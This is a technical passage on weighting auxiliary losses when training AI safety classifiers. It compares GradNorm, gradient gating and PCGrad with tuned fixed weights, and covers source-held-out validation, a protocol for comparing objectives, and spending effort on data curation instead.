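Scaling an auxiliary loss to match the main loss can be a poor choice for a safety classifier when the auxiliary task is easy. If the main loss is 0.35 and the refusal detection loss is 0.07, refusal detection gets five times the main task's weight. As the refusal loss approaches zero, its gradient shrinks but its weight grows, so the task can keep influencing the encoder long after the classifier has learned it.

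In one test on street scenes, the depth error was 0.640 pixels for a network trained only on depth, 0.573 with the best fixed weights and 0.533 with learned weights. All the networks used the same learning rate, but learned weights can grow as the losses fall, which raises the effective learning rate. Part of the gain could therefore come from larger steps rather than a better balance between tasks.

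#### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, instead try to make tasks train at similar speeds. For each task i, they divide the current loss by its starting value, then divide the result by the average of this ratio across tasks. This gives r_i, which is large for tasks that are learning slowly. The target length for the task's weighted gradient is

average gradient length × r_i^α

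where α controls how strongly the method helps slow tasks. At each step, GradNorm changes the weights to reduce the total gap between the actual and target lengths:

w_i ← w_i − η_w · ∂/∂w_i Σ_j |G_j − target_j|

Here G_j is the length of task j's weighted gradient and η_w is the step size for the weights. The targets count as constants in this calculation. The method then rescales the weights so they sum to the number of tasks.

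Suppose the main and refusal losses both started at 0.70 and are now 0.35 and 0.07, so their values of r are about 1.67 and 0.33. With α = 1.5, the target gradient for the main task is about 11 times as long as the one for refusals. GradNorm therefore reduces the influence of an easy auxiliary task, while uncertainty weighting increases its weight.

Chen and colleagues calculate the gradients only in the last shared layer, which added about 5% to training time on one benchmark. GradNorm did better than equal weights on all three tasks on that benchmark. Fixed weights derived from GradNorm did about as well, slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on the third. This suggests that much of the benefit came from a better average balance, not from changing the weights during training.

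#### Gradient gating and gradient surgery

Du and colleagues use the angle between the gradients to decide when to apply the auxiliary loss. Their update is

g = g_main + g_aux · max(0, cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the gradients. A simpler version adds the whole auxiliary gradient when cos φ is positive and nothing when it is negative. They mostly used this version because small batches give noisy estimates of the angle.

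With small enough steps, gating an auxiliary loss provably leads to a local minimum of the main loss, even if that minimum relies on a shortcut. Gating does not guarantee faster training, and it slowed training in one example. In a test with unrelated image classes, the gate did not start blocking the harmful auxiliary task until about step 15,000.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If g_i and g_j have a negative inner product, the method replaces g_i with

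g_i − (g_i·g_j/‖g_j‖²)·g_j

and adjusts g_j in the same way, using the original g_i. It then adds the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay the same.

As a two-dimensional example of conflicting gradients, let g_main = (1, 0) and g_aux = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1, and the angle between them is 135 degrees. PCGrad changes the main gradient to (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) and the auxiliary gradient to (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). The table compares the resulting updates. Its last two columns show how fast each loss initially falls per unit of step size, and a negative number means that the loss rises.

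| Method | Update | Fall in main loss | Fall in auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Gating | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Projecting only the auxiliary gradient | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

PCGrad treats both tasks as equally important, which halves progress on the main loss. A developer who cares only about the main task could project only the auxiliary gradient and leave the main one unchanged, as in the last row.

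The PCGrad update also equals 2·g_main + 1.5·g_aux, so at this step it is the same as an ordinary update with λ = 0.75 and twice the learning rate. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad is always equivalent to changing the loss weights from step to step.

PCGrad stops if two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With Du and colleagues' main loss (θ − 10)² and auxiliary loss θ², this happens everywhere between 0 and 10. Starting from θ = −20 and taking small steps, PCGrad stops just past 0, where the main loss is about 100. Equal weights reach θ = 5, where the main loss is 25, and gating reaches θ = 10, where it is zero. Yu and colleagues point out that exact opposition is unlikely in real training, because each batch gives slightly different gradients.

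*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which introduced PCGrad, argues that conflicts between task gradients matter mainly when one gradient is much larger and the loss is sharply curved. A step can then help the dominant task less than expected and harm the other task more than expected. With three or more tasks, PCGrad applies its projections in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this random order matters in practice, which suggests that removing conflicts does not always explain PCGrad's success.

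### Do automatic weights beat fixed ones?

Two studies from 2022 found that fixed weights match these methods when the model is trained well. Kurin and colleagues compared equal weights with PCGrad and several similar methods on three image benchmarks and on simulated robot tasks. They combined equal weights with ordinary ways to reduce overfitting, such as early stopping and penalties on large model parameters. No method consistently did better than equal weights, and PCGrad was about 35 times slower on a benchmark with 40 tasks.

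Their explanation is that the special methods reduce overfitting. Without other protection against it, models trained with equal weights began to overfit earlier, but early stopping was enough for them to match the special methods. Fifty and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they trained for a fixed 100 epochs without early stopping. Uncertainty weighting, GradNorm and PCGrad all did worse than with early stopping, but clearly beat equal weights.

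Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the best fixed weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). For each pair of translation tasks, they trained 54 models with different weights and learning rates. GradNorm, PCGrad and the other multi-task optimization methods they tested never improved on the best trade-offs that fixed weights achieved. In most runs, the automatic weights barely changed.

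The pair of tasks closest to an auxiliary setup was translation into French, with about 41 million examples, and translation into Romanian, with 610,000. The best model used a fixed mix of roughly 30% and 70%. The automatic methods stayed near equal weights and did much worse on test data.

The special methods also more than halved training speed because they needed a separate gradient for each task. Xin and colleagues found that a network four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at about the same speed and did better on both tasks.

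The two studies reached different conclusions about equal weights. On a street-scene benchmark, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave segmentation less than 20% of the total weight, because its loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss. Kurin and colleagues found no clear advantage over equal weights on the same benchmark. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point, but it is still worth searching for better ones.

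Poor tuning could explain many of the earlier claims. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues found that shifting such a grid changed the best score by six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Repeating a run with new seeds therefore isn't enough to show that a small gain is real. Four earlier papers reported average errors ranging from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad on the same face benchmark. In Xin and colleagues' tests, PCGrad and fixed weights differed by only 0.12 points.

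Li and colleagues set weights automatically, using uncertainty weighting to train the heads but giving the main task priority in the encoder. They scale each auxiliary gradient to the length of the main gradient, then multiply it by a weight below 1 that falls as the task's uncertainty rises. This suits auxiliary objectives better than methods that treat every task equally.

Goldfeder and colleagues let their agent choose a weight for each example as well as a label. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 76% to 80.9%. The 2022 results do not rule out such gains, because a fixed task weight applies equally to every example. But the agent was still rewarded on training data, so it could give the most weight to examples from which the model learns a shortcut.

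All these comparisons used test data similar to the training data, so they don't show whether automatic weights would help a safety classifier on unfamiliar text.

### Why ordinary validation picks the wrong weight

How well a search for λ works depends on the data used to compare the candidates. In the two-feature example where the shortcut is more reliable than the core feature, a search on held-out data from the training sources would always choose a λ too small to stop the classifier from following the shortcut. Adding validation data from the same sources would make this wrong choice more certain.

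*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each with several sources. It tests classifiers on a source they did not train on. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned all methods with the same care, none did much better than ordinary training on the pooled sources.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ways of choosing a method's settings. Choosing them with validation data from the test source gave better results than choosing them with data from the training sources, so ordinary validation, which uses the training sources, had missed better classifiers. The researchers therefore argue that a method for handling new sources is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

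In DomainBed, holding out one training source for validation did no better on average than ordinary validation. With only a few sources, the held-out one may differ from the training data in a way that has little to do with the final test. If group names predict hate on both Twitter and Wikipedia, validating on Wikipedia will not reveal that a classifier learned this shortcut from Twitter. A developer needs several held-out sources, including at least one where the suspected shortcut fails.

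### A protocol for comparing objectives

A fair test divides the data by source rather than at random. A developer with forum comments, red-team chats, crowd-written prompts, agent logs and labelled production traffic could train on three of these, choose the settings on a fourth, and keep the fifth for a single final test. Repeating the experiment with different sources held out shows whether a gain depends on one of them. Datasets that share prompts, such as BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, should count as one source.

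The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Suppose every setting of both methods has the same true accuracy, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. On average, the best of 5 settings will score about 1.2 points too high, and the best of 20 about 1.9. A developer who tried 5 settings of the baseline and 20 of the new method would see a false gain of about 0.7 points. Scores on the final test source avoid this bias, provided nobody uses them to choose settings. The search should cover learning rates and stopping times as well as λ.

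After choosing the settings, the developer should repeat each version with new seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Detecting a one-point gain with reasonable confidence takes at least eight runs of each version.

Developers should compare classifiers at the same false-positive rate. They can set each classifier's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of harmless texts, then compare the share of harmful texts that each one catches. If all the classifiers use the same threshold instead, an auxiliary objective can seem to help only because it shifted the scores. With 10,000 harmless texts, a classifier that flags 1% of them makes about 100 false alarms, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% of its value. Estimating a rate of 0.1% equally well takes 100,000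 harmless texts.

The developer won't have labels for resetting the threshold after deployment, so they should also set it on the validation source and measure the resulting false-positive rate on the final test source.

Two controls help identify the cause of a gain. One uses the auxiliary texts without the auxiliary loss, and the other is Caruana's shuffle test.

| Version | Auxiliary texts | Auxiliary labels |
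|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None |
| Text control | Yes | None |
| Shuffled control | Yes | Shuffled |
| Full version | Yes | Real |

If the text control does as well as the full version, the extra text explains the gain. When the extra texts have safety labels, the developer can run this control simply by setting λ to zero. Without those labels, the developer can train the control to predict the words in the extra texts, but should then add the same word-prediction loss to the shuffled and full versions.

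For the shuffled control, the developer should also try shuffling the auxiliary labels only among texts with the same safety label. A harm category, for example, usually implies that a text is unsafe. Shuffling categories only among unsafe texts preserves this information but removes the link between each text and its type of harm. If a gain remains after this shuffle, it may come from training on the safety label twice.

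### Spending the effort on data instead

The protocol can require dozens of training runs, so a developer should ask whether putting the same effort into data would achieve more. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI added either the 69,000 curated examples or the adversarial loss to training on public data. The table gives the resulting area under the precision-recall curve on production traffic.

| Category | Public data only | With curated examples | With adversarial loss |
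|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.491 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.759 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.369 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.281 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.453 |

The curated examples raised the score for hate by 0.134, almost twice as much as the adversarial loss, but the adversarial loss did far better on self-harm and graphic violence. Curated examples are a good choice when a developer knows which error to correct and can write examples that break the shortcut. The comparison doesn't account for effort: people had to design and curate them, while the adversarial loss needed only unlabelled production texts.

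Choosing which texts to label can also make a small labelling budget more effective. In another experiment, Markov and colleagues ran three rounds, and in each they scored 500,000 production texts and labelled about 2,000 of them. They favoured texts that the classifier scored as probably harmful or was unsure about. This found 10 to 22 times as much undesired content as random sampling, depending on the category, and improved performance more in every category.

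They also used classifiers to find labelling mistakes. They split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to check the labels in the other half. People then reviewed a sample of the texts where the classifier's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all such texts.

Markov and colleagues found that their classifier got worse when they added twice as many uncurated synthetic examples as they had existing labelled examples. They suspect that noise in the synthetic labels outweighed the benefit of extra examples because their dataset was already large and high-quality.

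### What developers disclose

Markov and colleagues report the formula for the adversarial loss, its weight of 0.01, the number of seeds and separate results for eight harm categories. They say they chose the weight empirically, but do not list the other values they tried or explain how they compared them. The results are averages of three runs with no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether small differences are real. Privacy and legal restrictions prevented OpenAI from releasing its production test data, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

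Anthropic published the loss for its original Constitutional Classifiers but no test of the next-token term, so outsiders can't tell how much that term helped.

Even the published weights are hard to reuse. UniGuard's weight of 0.3 is 30 times OpenAI's, but its auxiliary objective didn't necessarily have more influence, because the gradients may differ in size. Developers could make their weights comparable by also reporting the average length of the weighted auxiliary gradient in the shared encoder, divided by the length of the main gradient.
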